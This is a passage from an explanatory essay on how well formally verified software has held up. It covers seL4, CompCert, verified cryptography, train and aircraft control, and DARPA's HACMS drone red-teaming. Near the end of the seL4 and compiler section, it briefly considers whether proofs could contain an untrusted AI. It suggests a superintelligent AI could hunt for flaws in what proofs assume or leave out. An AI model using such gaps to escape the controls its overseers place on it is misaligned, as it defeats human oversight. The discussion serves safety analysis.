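| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness, including 9 for reusable tools and libraries | 20.5 |
| Optimised path for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Machine code | 2 |
| Verified description of how to set up a system | 2 |

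The proofs took about 29 person-years, 13 times as much work as the kernel itself. By then the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of Isabelle, nearly 50 for every line of kernel code.

Whether verification is expensive depends on the comparison. The kernel and its first proof together cost $362 a line, and Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating the work for a new kernel would cost $127 a line. The industry's rule of thumb for a lower level of security certification was about $1,000 a line, so proof looks cheap for software that needs such a certificate. But hardly any software does, and by the same estimates the repeat would still cost twice as much as writing a similar kernel with no assurance.

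Changes to verified code also require more proof work. A local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but it violated invariants that much of the proof depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

People have verified little software by hand because the proofs take so much work. The seL4-specific part of the first proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 12,600 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because in tightly connected code each new invariant must be proved to hold under every existing operation.

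Testing, student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one place in the code checked for a null value instead.

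### The record since 2009

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, including on aircraft. Nobody has found an integrity violation in verified code since the team completed the integrity proof. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of kernel code that the proofs leave out, and defects in mature but unverified versions of seL4, such as the multicore version.

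This comparison is useful because the unproved parts belong to the same project and presumably had similar care. But the record is the project's own, and a "functional correctness defect" is a departure from the specification, so a mistake in the specification itself wouldn't count. This is partly why the project also tests verified code, to confirm that the specification matches what the developers intended.

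seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be right for the guarantee to hold:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
- the hardware itself, which must behave as the model predicts and be free of tampering;
- the management of caches and of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recently used memory addresses;
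- any device that can write to memory directly, since it could overwrite the kernel.

The confidentiality proof also assumes that its hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The foundation says this assumption is false, so the proof rules out leaks only through the channels in the model.

Some of these assumptions have caused trouble. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit Arm. A program could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel did not check for this. The proofs assume that cache operations work correctly and do not affect the kernel's own behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly.

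The proofs also differ by processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the processors for which the machine code has a proof.

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
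|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | none listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | proved in 2026 | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit x86, used in most PCs and servers | proved | none listed | none listed |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, writes that a proof for a multicore version is in progress. Which proofs apply to a product that "uses seL4" therefore depends on its processor and settings.

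### CompCert and the random programs

The central theorem about the C compiler CompCert, called semantic preservation, excludes errors that the compiler might introduce into a correct program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, a paper about porting CompCert to Lean with AI agents, state it as a simulation between two programs, much like the relation R for seL4. Let *p* be a C program, *a* an assembly program and Beh(x) the set of behaviours that an observer could see from program x, such as its outputs. For every *p* that cannot go wrong and every *a*, the theorem implies:

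compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(p)

In words, if the compiler succeeds, the assembly program does only what the C program allows. The relation is ⊆ rather than = because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as which function to call first in f() + g().

The theorem covers only programs that "cannot go wrong", which excludes those with undefined behaviour. The C standard gives no meaning to such behaviour, and reading past the end of an array is one example. If a program contains such an error, the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the point where the error occurs. The theorem also doesn't ensure that compilation will succeed, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It covers only the steps between reading the program text and printing the assembly code, so errors in reading or printing can still produce a faulty program.

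Building and proving CompCert for the first time required roughly three person-years of work, and the result ran to 42,000 lines of Rocq. One way its developers saved work was to leave a difficult algorithm unverified and check its results. For example, an untrusted procedure proposes how to assign a program's variables to the processor's registers, and a verified checker accepts or rejects the assignment.

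*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports the best independent test of CompCert. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made an error. Over three years they tested eleven compilers and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

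CompCert's few errors were in parts its proof did not cover or in its model of the processor. Csmith found wrong code caused by the front end, which reads the program and which the proof did not then cover. It also found that CompCert's model of PowerPC processors put no limit on the size of memory offsets. Some PowerPC instructions hold the offset in a 16-bit field, so the compiler sometimes produced an offset too large for the field.

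In a passage that the seL4 Foundation quotes, Yang and colleagues report that CompCert's middle stage, which optimises the program, had none of the bugs they had found in that stage of every other compiler. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent searching.

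The compiler results are stronger evidence than seL4's own record, because outsiders tested verified and unverified compilers with the same tool. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since CompCert performed fewer optimisations than its larger rivals, and code that does less has fewer places for bugs. But a smaller compiler would still be expected to have some bugs, and the tool found none in the part of CompCert that the proof covered.

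### Three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could make a program pass as verified after the prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right and the part the developers had set out to prove correct.

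They also built tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing of the assumptions behind the proofs would thus have caught most of the bugs.

### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because its algorithms have exact published definitions. HACL*, a library verified in the language F*, has run in the Firefox browser and in Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes its nine years of use. Bhargavan and his colleagues twice found errors in the specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in the connecting code, for example in the handling of byte order on computers that the developers had not tested. The library has only about 1,800 lines of this connecting code, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

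Apple released proofs in May 2026 for parts of corecrypto, the cryptographic library on more than 2.5 billion of its devices. The proofs cover ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing messages. Both methods are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Apple's engineers translated their C code by hand into a modelling language called Cryptol and used a tool to verify that the model matches the code. They then used a translation tool to convert the model into Isabelle, where they proved it equivalent to the official American standard, which they had also translated by hand. This took more than 50,000 proof steps. Apple had written some routines in assembly code for speed, and the engineers proved each one equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

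The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that would have produced wrong output in rare cases, and existing tests might not have detected it. It also exposed an error in someone else's proof, which the engineers repaired for the values they use. Apple still has to trust its compiler, and one of its tools could not cover all message lengths for ML-DSA. This is good evidence that proofs catch errors before release, but the proofs are too new to have much of a track record in use.

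Libcrux, a library by the company Cryspen, has fared much worse. When the messaging app Signal adopted the library's ML-KEM code, Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) that Cryspen had formally verified the code for functional correctness. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm that audits cryptography, recounts that late in 2025 libcrux was found to produce wrong outputs on some platforms without warning. Bhargavan says he introduced the bug himself, in unverified fallback code that his test machines never ran.

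In February 2026 Symbolic Software published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. One was a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption scheme then reused a one-time number, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

Bhargavan gives the maintainers' side in a page dated 12 February. He writes that libcrux is young and only partly verified, that each part's documentation lists what Cryspen has proved, and that the unverified code needs ordinary testing and review. He adds that, as of that date, nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

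Symbolic Software replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs" and reports two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one in a proof. The first error is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM compresses numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. Expanding *y* means finding the whole number nearest to 3329·y/2ᵈ, and the usual way is to add half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

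⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead, a number someone had evidently copied from compression, where it is correct because the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gave 1664/2 = 832. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the results differ for every input at five values of d, including 11. With d = 11 and y = 0, both formulas give 0.

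The second error was a missing conversion, so the specification added two quantities in different representations, like adding the frequencies of a sound to its waveform. The error in the proof was a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

The running code was correct on both points where the specification was wrong, so anyone who had completed a proof connecting the code to the specification would have discovered the mismatch. But the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant modules without checking them. By default, they also made it accept the module with the false lemma unchecked, although Cryspen's status page listed that module as fully verified. Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned on full checking.

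No checker had examined the proofs, so these three errors are poor evidence against proof checking. They do strongly suggest that users can't rely on the word "verified" without knowing which checks somebody ran. Bhargavan wrote his page before the errors became public, so it doesn't cover them, but he does say that Cryspen had begun to make its documentation more precise.

The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes but later adopted them. Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient.

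*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the count to thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so the count comes from one party to the dispute. He found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon Web Services, but reports large differences between the two projects in documenting their limits and running their proofs automatically.

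### Leaks through time and hardware

A program can be correct and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. For example, a password check might compare letters from left to right and stop at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, but a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the password one letter at a time.

Verification can catch some of these leaks. Cryspen's method forbids operations whose duration depends on secret data. Bhargavan reports in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that this exposed KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several widely used implementations. But the method checks only the source code, and a compiler can reintroduce leaks.

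The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploit the processor itself. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that path before the branch is decided. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stay in the cache, where later access to them is faster.

Suppose a kernel reads a[i] only after checking that *i* is within the list. An attacker first trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed, then supplies an *i* that is too large. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret beyond the end of the list and uses it to choose another memory location to fetch. The processor discards the results when the check fails, but the fetched location is now faster to access, so the attacker can work out the secret by timing memory accesses.

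A proof that the kernel never reads past the end of a list remains valid even though the attacker has the secret, because the forbidden read never happens in the mathematical model of the C program. Klein and colleagues had warned of this type of gap in 2014, writing that their models contain no notion of time and very little about caches. Heiser (2020), in *seL4 State of the Union*, writes that the verification gives the best possible guarantee of separation in space but no guarantee of separation in time. He proposes "time protection", additional mechanisms against timing leaks.

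Proofs about timing also depend on what manufacturers publish. The seL4 team calculated an upper limit on how long the kernel could delay its response to an interrupt. On one Arm processor, the limit was 481 microseconds, and the longest measured delay was 95 microseconds. According to Heiser, the analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the team only recently redid it for open-source RISC-V processors.

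### Where the faults lay

The faults in these systems fall into four groups. Most were in unproved code. Some were in specifications, some came from wrong assumptions about the machine, such as the PowerPC offset and the behaviour of caches, and a few were in the tools. The libcrux lemma needs a category of its own, because nobody had checked the proof. The two studies that counted bugs give these figures:

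| Location of the fault | Fonseca and colleagues | Kobeissi |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code | 11 | 9 |
| Specification | 3 | 3 |
| Verification tool | 2 | 0 |
| Unchecked proof | 0 | 1 |

Of 29 faults, 20 were in unproved code. This is not a general rate, because both studies searched where they expected to find something instead of sampling verified software at random. The tools may also deserve more scrutiny than two bugs suggest. In *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software criticises hax, the part of the trusted base that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*.

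Still, none of these studies of kernels, compilers, distributed systems and cryptography found a program that violated a theorem whose proof had passed a checker and whose assumptions were true. Such a violation is impossible if the checker is sound and the mathematical model of the programming language is accurate, so the record is decent evidence that both usually are. The strongest evidence comes from Csmith's long search for compiler bugs.

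This supports the first step of Tegmark and Omohundro's path. Proofs about software do rule out the faults they cover, including faults that years of testing would probably miss. But the evidence comes from small programs that were developed by verification experts and mostly had stable, precise specifications.

There is weaker support for the broader claim that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. Spectre did something that was provably impossible in the model used for the proofs. With a published list of assumptions, reviewers know where to look and don't have to suspect millions of lines equally, but attackers can use the same list. Verified systems have so far been tested by ordinary use and a few determined researchers. An AI that could search for flaws in what the proofs assume or leave out, across every verified system at once, would be a harder test.

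Developers can reduce the assumptions a proof depends on. The seL4 team removed the need to trust the compiler, and other groups have verified assembly code and some hardware management. Each step requires a more detailed model of the machine, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, which people have to test by other means.

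## Can proofs about control software cover the physical machine?

Driverless trains have run on line 14 of the Paris Métro since October 1998 under software whose safety functions have machine-checked proofs. This record is more than ten years longer than seL4's, and faults in the software could make trains collide. But a proof about the software is only part of the case that a train is safe, because the train also needs working brakes and sensors that report its position correctly.

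### The Métro without drivers

RATP, which runs the Métro, turned to formal methods because it had doubts about SACEM, an earlier train-protection system with more than 60,000 lines of code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) recounts that engineers modelled the finished code in a mathematical notation and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which they corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989. RATP then helped develop the B method, in which engineers write the mathematical model before the code, into an industrial tool.

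Engineers using the B method write an abstract model of what the software must do and refine it in steps until it is close enough to a program for a tool to translate into code. At each step the tool generates *proof obligations*, the logical conditions that must hold for the refinement to be valid. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models for line 14 and generated 86,000 lines of Ada code from them.

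The proofs took little human effort. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, reports 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved about 92 per cent of them automatically, and people proved the other 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months. The part of the first seL4 proof that was specific to the kernel took 11 person-years, for a tenth as much code. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 7.1 person-months leave out the work of writing the models, and because code written in B has no pointers, which cause much of the difficulty in verifying a kernel. Still, the comparison suggests that control software is easier to verify than seL4 would lead one to expect.

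The proofs cover only functions that matter for safety. For example, a safety specification might require that the software never let a train enter a section of track that another train occupies, but not that trains arrive on time.

*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports that nobody found a bug in validation, tests on the line or operation after the proofs were complete, and that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, writes in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software continues to guarantee the line's safety. This is a good record, but it comes from organisations with a stake in the method, and no outsider seems to have searched the software for bugs as researchers searched compilers with Csmith. Trains on a dedicated line also repeat much the same journeys every day, so the software may have met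 fewer unusual situations in 25 years of operation than one would expect.

A proof about the software doesn't help if the processor miscalculates. The line 14 engineers therefore combined the B method with a *coded processor*, which stores numbers in a form that reveals hardware errors. A simple version multiplies every number by 7 before storing it. The numbers 3 and 5 become 21 and 35, and their sum, 56, is again a multiple of 7. A fault that flips one bit of the sum changes it by a power of two, so it is no longer a multiple of 7 and the system can stop the train. The real scheme is more elaborate but works on the same principle. It makes an undetected error very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the hardware is correct.

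### Proving that a car stops in time

Proving something about a vehicle's movement requires modeling what happens between the computer's decisions. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a *hybrid system* as discrete control software interacting with continuous physical motion, as in cars, trains and aircraft.

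Consider a car travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. At least once every ε seconds its computer decides either to brake, which slows the car at a rate *b*, or to accelerate at a rate *A*. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, accepts models that mix ordinary program commands with differential equations. In a slightly simplified notation, the car looks like this:

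```
repeat any number of times:
    either   a := -b
    or       a := A,  allowed only if d ≥ S
    then move for at most ε seconds:
             d' = -v,  v' = a,  with v ≥ 0
```

The prime marks a rate of change, so d′ = −v means the distance shrinks at the car's speed. The model always lets the computer brake, but lets it accelerate only if the distance is at least *S*. The theorem to prove is that a car that can stop in time at the start will never hit the obstacle, however many times the loop runs and whichever permitted choices the computer makes.

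The value of *S* follows from school physics. A car that brakes from speed *v* needs v²/(2b) to stop. If it first accelerates for a whole cycle, it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances gives:

S = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The proof uses the invariant v² ≤ 2bd, which means that the car can still stop in time. The test on *S* ensures that a cycle of acceleration preserves the invariant. Braking also preserves it, because v² − 2bd then changes at the rate 2v(−b) − 2b(−v), which is zero. As with the mass on a spring, the proof doesn't require simulating the motion, and the result holds for any positive values of *A*, *b* and ε.

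With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, *S* is 42.8 metres. If the obstacle is exactly that far away, the car may accelerate for one more cycle. It gets about 2 metres closer, reaches 20.2 m/s, and then has just enough room to stop.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car needs 53.0 metres to stop but has only 42.8, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it applies only to a car with stronger braking.

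Other errors in the model have similar effects. If the computer sometimes takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the car needs 45.7 metres even with good brakes. An upper limit on a kernel's response time, such as the one the seL4 team calculated, is therefore useful in a proof about a vehicle. If the distance sensor reads one metre too far, a car that uses all the room it is allowed will hit the obstacle.

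An engineer can allow for weaker brakes by using 4 m/s² in the formula. If the real brakes are at least that strong, v² − 2bd can only fall while the car is braking, and the guarantee holds. This is a simple case of Ammann's sound overapproximation, since the model need not predict the braking exactly. It also illustrates Dickson's objection, because the theorem can't establish how well the tyres will grip next winter. Somebody has to measure that or install a runtime monitor that detects when braking is weaker than assumed. The assumption can also be too cautious to be practical. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the same formula requires 206 metres, and a car that always kept that distance would be of little use in a city.

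### Aircraft collision avoidance

A much larger test of this approach is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has developed to prevent mid-air collisions between airliners. It gives the pilot one of 16 vertical instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or the message "clear of conflict" (no action needed). It chooses between them using a huge table of scores for each instruction in each situation. The designers had a computer optimise these scores to balance the risk of collision against needless alarms, instead of writing rules themselves.

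Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team to verify a version of the system called run 13 (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The specification was unusually clear in that the system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The other aircraft must therefore stay out of a zone shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft.

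Absolute safety was impossible to prove, because no instruction can help two aircraft that are already too close. The table was also too large for direct verification. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked, for each instruction, from which positions and speeds it would be safe to follow. They called this set the *safe region*. Their model assumes the following:

- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, without turning or reacting;
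- the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed;
- the pilot obeys most instructions within 5 seconds, changing vertical speed at a rate of at least a quarter of gravity;
- the system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.

If the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, a compliant pilot must at least accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then hold it. This minimum path is a curve followed by a straight line, and a pilot who climbs harder will be above it. If the other aircraft stays below or to the side of the puck as the puck moves along this path, no permitted response can cause a near collision.

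Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that aircraft remain safe under any sequence of instructions, as long as each instruction is within its safe region when the system gives it. They also proved that an explicit formula describes the same regions, so anyone can check an instruction by arithmetic without simulating the flight. The theorem doesn't depend on the contents of the table, so they could reuse it for later versions.

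They then applied the formula to all 648.6 billion grid points of the real table. Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, they found that the table's instruction was outside its safe region at 15.2 billion points (2.3 per cent), although a safe alternative existed.

In one failure, the instruction "do not climb" turned a safe crossing into a near collision. Two aircraft are flying towards each other, 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they cross in altitude after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. If the pilot obeys the instruction at once, her aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. When the two aircraft meet,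 22 seconds after the start, the other has descended 1,111 feet and is only 67 feet below hers. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to the table's poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

"Clear of conflict" failed in other cases. In one, the other aircraft is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, and it is descending. The table gives no instruction, so the pilot might begin to climb. Even if the system tells her one second later to descend, the aircraft come too close. An immediate instruction to descend would prevent this.

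The table was not necessarily safe at the other 97.7 per cent of points, because they include situations in which no instruction was provably safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts these situations separately for the 196 billion points at which no earlier instruction was in force. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, 5 to 7 per cent of these points had no provably safe instruction, and at about 8 per cent the table failed to choose one that existed.

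But many of these failures would do no harm, because ACAS X can give a new instruction every second. It often starts with a mild one, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second set of regions and proved that, from anywhere in them, a later instruction can still prevent a collision. Under this test, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, at most 0.14 per cent of the table. In one of them, the pilot is already descending, another aircraft above her is descending faster, and the instruction in the table is to maintain her descent. Even the strongest descent that ACAS X can order is too slow to avoid the other aircraft, but an order to climb would have avoided it.

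The comparison with the table is a very thorough test rather than a proof, because in flight the system also calculates scores for situations between the grid points, and Jeannin and colleagues did not check those. The development team had also found the faulty "do not climb" behaviour independently, through simulation. The proof still gave a precise standard for judging billions of entries, and the failures supplied new test cases for the full system. A table has entries that one can check one by one, unlike the neural networks that researchers have trained to replace it.

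Jeannin and colleagues suggested several ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X itself, for example by checking each instruction in flight and replacing it if it fails the check. This would deal with errors in the table but not with errors in the model. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and an earlier collision-avoidance system gave conflicting advice. A model in which pilots always obey the system does not cover that kind of accident. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses also severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits their value in real encounters. Their paper, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, models the encounter as a game to relax this restriction.

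### A drone and a helicopter under attack

Neither the Métro proofs nor the safe regions deal with someone who breaks into the vehicle's computer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, addressed this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

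In 2013 a "red team" of professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original Little Bird. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

The researchers first rebuilt the quadcopter's software, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines with formal methods (DARPA, 2025). The quadcopter had one computer for flying and a mission computer for the camera and communication with the ground. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project history, records that the quadcopter was flying with a small operating system called eChronos by January 2014, and that seL4 was running on the Little Bird two months later.

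Formal methods were far from covering all the software on the vehicles, so the researchers relied on seL4 to keep the parts separate. On the quadcopter's mission computer, they put the camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi connection inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running ordinary Linux. The virtual machine could reach the flight computer only through a small cryptographic component, which forwarded only commands from the real ground station. An attacker who fully controlled Linux could send messages to this component but could not read its keys or bypass it.

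This argument holds only if the running system matches the design. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and a mistake in one of them could open a second route to the flight computer. The researchers therefore used a tool called CAmkES to generate the configuration from a diagram of the components and to produce an Isabelle proof that the configuration follows the diagram. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing's engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of the rebuilding. This affects the method's cost because a company can reuse the kernel's proof without employing the people who wrote it.

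In February 2017 the rebuilt Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, with test pilots on board, while the red team attacked it. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. DARPA later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, to try to take over the quadcopter. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded.

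The red team had taken over the original helicopter, so its failure against the rebuilt one is strong evidence that the new design made a difference. But participants described the result in different terms. Darren Cofer of the aerospace company Rockwell Collins said, in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), that his team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security, and its account of the quadcopter assumes that the cryptography is sound and excludes radio jamming. Cofer's statement is true only of attacks that the proofs and their assumptions cover.

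Commands from the real ground station can also do harm. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that HACMS did not address how apparently harmless commands might make a drone fail. For example, a command to turn sharply might be safe in calm air but dangerous in a strong wind. The cryptographic component would forward it either way, because its job is to check who sent the command. Ruling out such commands would require a model of flight like the one for ACAS X, as well as a secure computer.

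DARPA's PROVERS programme continues this line of work. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team took software for coordinating several surveillance drones and ran it, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The test used real computers and simulated drones. Tegmark and Omohundro's barrier around untrusted AI would need something similar. Here seL4 guarantees control over the software's inputs and outputs, but engineers would still have to decide which outputs are safe for a drone.

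### How aviation certification treats proofs

For civil aircraft, the use of formal methods depends partly on whether they count towards certification. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets verification objectives, which developers usually meet through reviews and tests. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, explains how these objectives change when a developer uses formal methods instead. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA report, notes that developers can now get credit for a formal analysis without justifying it as an "alternative method".

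*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) describes the principle as a requirement that formal methods be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. For example, if an objective calls for evidence that code meets its detailed requirements, a proof may replace some tests, but the developer must then show that the proof covers what those tests would have covered.

DO-333 allows formal methods other than theorem proving. In a set of case studies for NASA, Cofer and Miller applied three methods to a flight guidance system with two redundant channels: theorem proving, model checking (which explores every state a model can reach) and abstract interpretation (which calculates the range of values each variable in a program could take). They showed how each method could supply evidence for particular objectives, but did not attempt a complete certification.

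The tools are an obstacle. A verifier needs scrutiny if a fault in it can lead it to accept a bad program and the developer has dropped the tests that might have caught the error. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool for such use. NASA notes that formal methods tools had rarely gone through this process, and it funded a study between 2014 and 2016 in which two of them underwent simulated qualification. Regulators therefore share the concern about the trusted base, and the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems suggest that it is reasonable.

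Credit under DO-333 also concerns the software's requirements, which other engineers derive from the aircraft's design. If the equivalent of the car's braking figure is wrong in the requirements, software proved to meet them will contain the same mistake. A proof about source code also cannot show that the code runs properly on the aircraft's own computer, so the developer still has to test it there.

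### Hybrid-system proofs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied these methods to self-driving software and used language models to do some of the proving. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) studies a component of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. It models a vehicle following a series of waypoints as a loop of control steps and continuous motion, like the car above, and verifies the model with KeYmaera X. The properties include liveness as well as safety, so the vehicle must also make progress, because a car that never moved would satisfy most safety specifications. A runtime monitor supplements the proof.

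Proofs about hybrid systems have usually required an expert to guide the prover. Kabra and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could do this instead. Their program has the model first analyse the problem in general terms, then write a proof script for the prover KeYmaera X to run. If the proof fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. KeYmaera X relies on outside software, such as the solver Z3, for arithmetic, so that software must be trusted too.

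Kabra and colleagues chose five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. One concerned a train whose air brakes take time to act and whose resistance to motion varies with its speed, a more realistic version of the stopping car. The others involved a nuclear reactor's coolant, a chemical reaction, an electrical oscillator and a population of predators and prey. GPT-5 proved all five. When they gave it a full list of previous attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two.

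The proofs were cheap. The researchers ran two batches of four attempts on each problem, and the calls to GPT-5 cost between $5.70 and $15.60 per problem in total. An expert had taken three days to prove the coolant problem by hand, while the first batch took 47 minutes and cost $6.90. In a harder task, the program had to work out which control decisions are safe, given only a model and an informal description of the desired strategy. It solved four of the five problems, but used up its $10 budget on the coolant problem.

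Five problems are a small sample, and Kabra and colleagues wrote the models themselves. The results are therefore evidence about proving, but they don't test Dickson's claim that modelling the world is the harder part.

The predator problem shows how much can depend on the model. A forest department must keep the number of prey, *x*, and the number of predators, *y*, above certain minimums forever. It can add animals but not remove them, and it doesn't know when it will next have the money to do so. The populations change according to these equations, in which *a*, *b*, *d* and *g* are positive constants:

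x′ = ax − bxy

y′ = dxy − gy

If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates of change are zero, so the populations stay constant. The winning strategy is to add exactly enough animals to reach this equilibrium, after which the department can wait for any length of time. This works if neither population starts above its equilibrium value and neither equilibrium value is below the required minimum. GPT-5 found this argument and turned it into a 49-line proof script, which KeYmaera X accepted.

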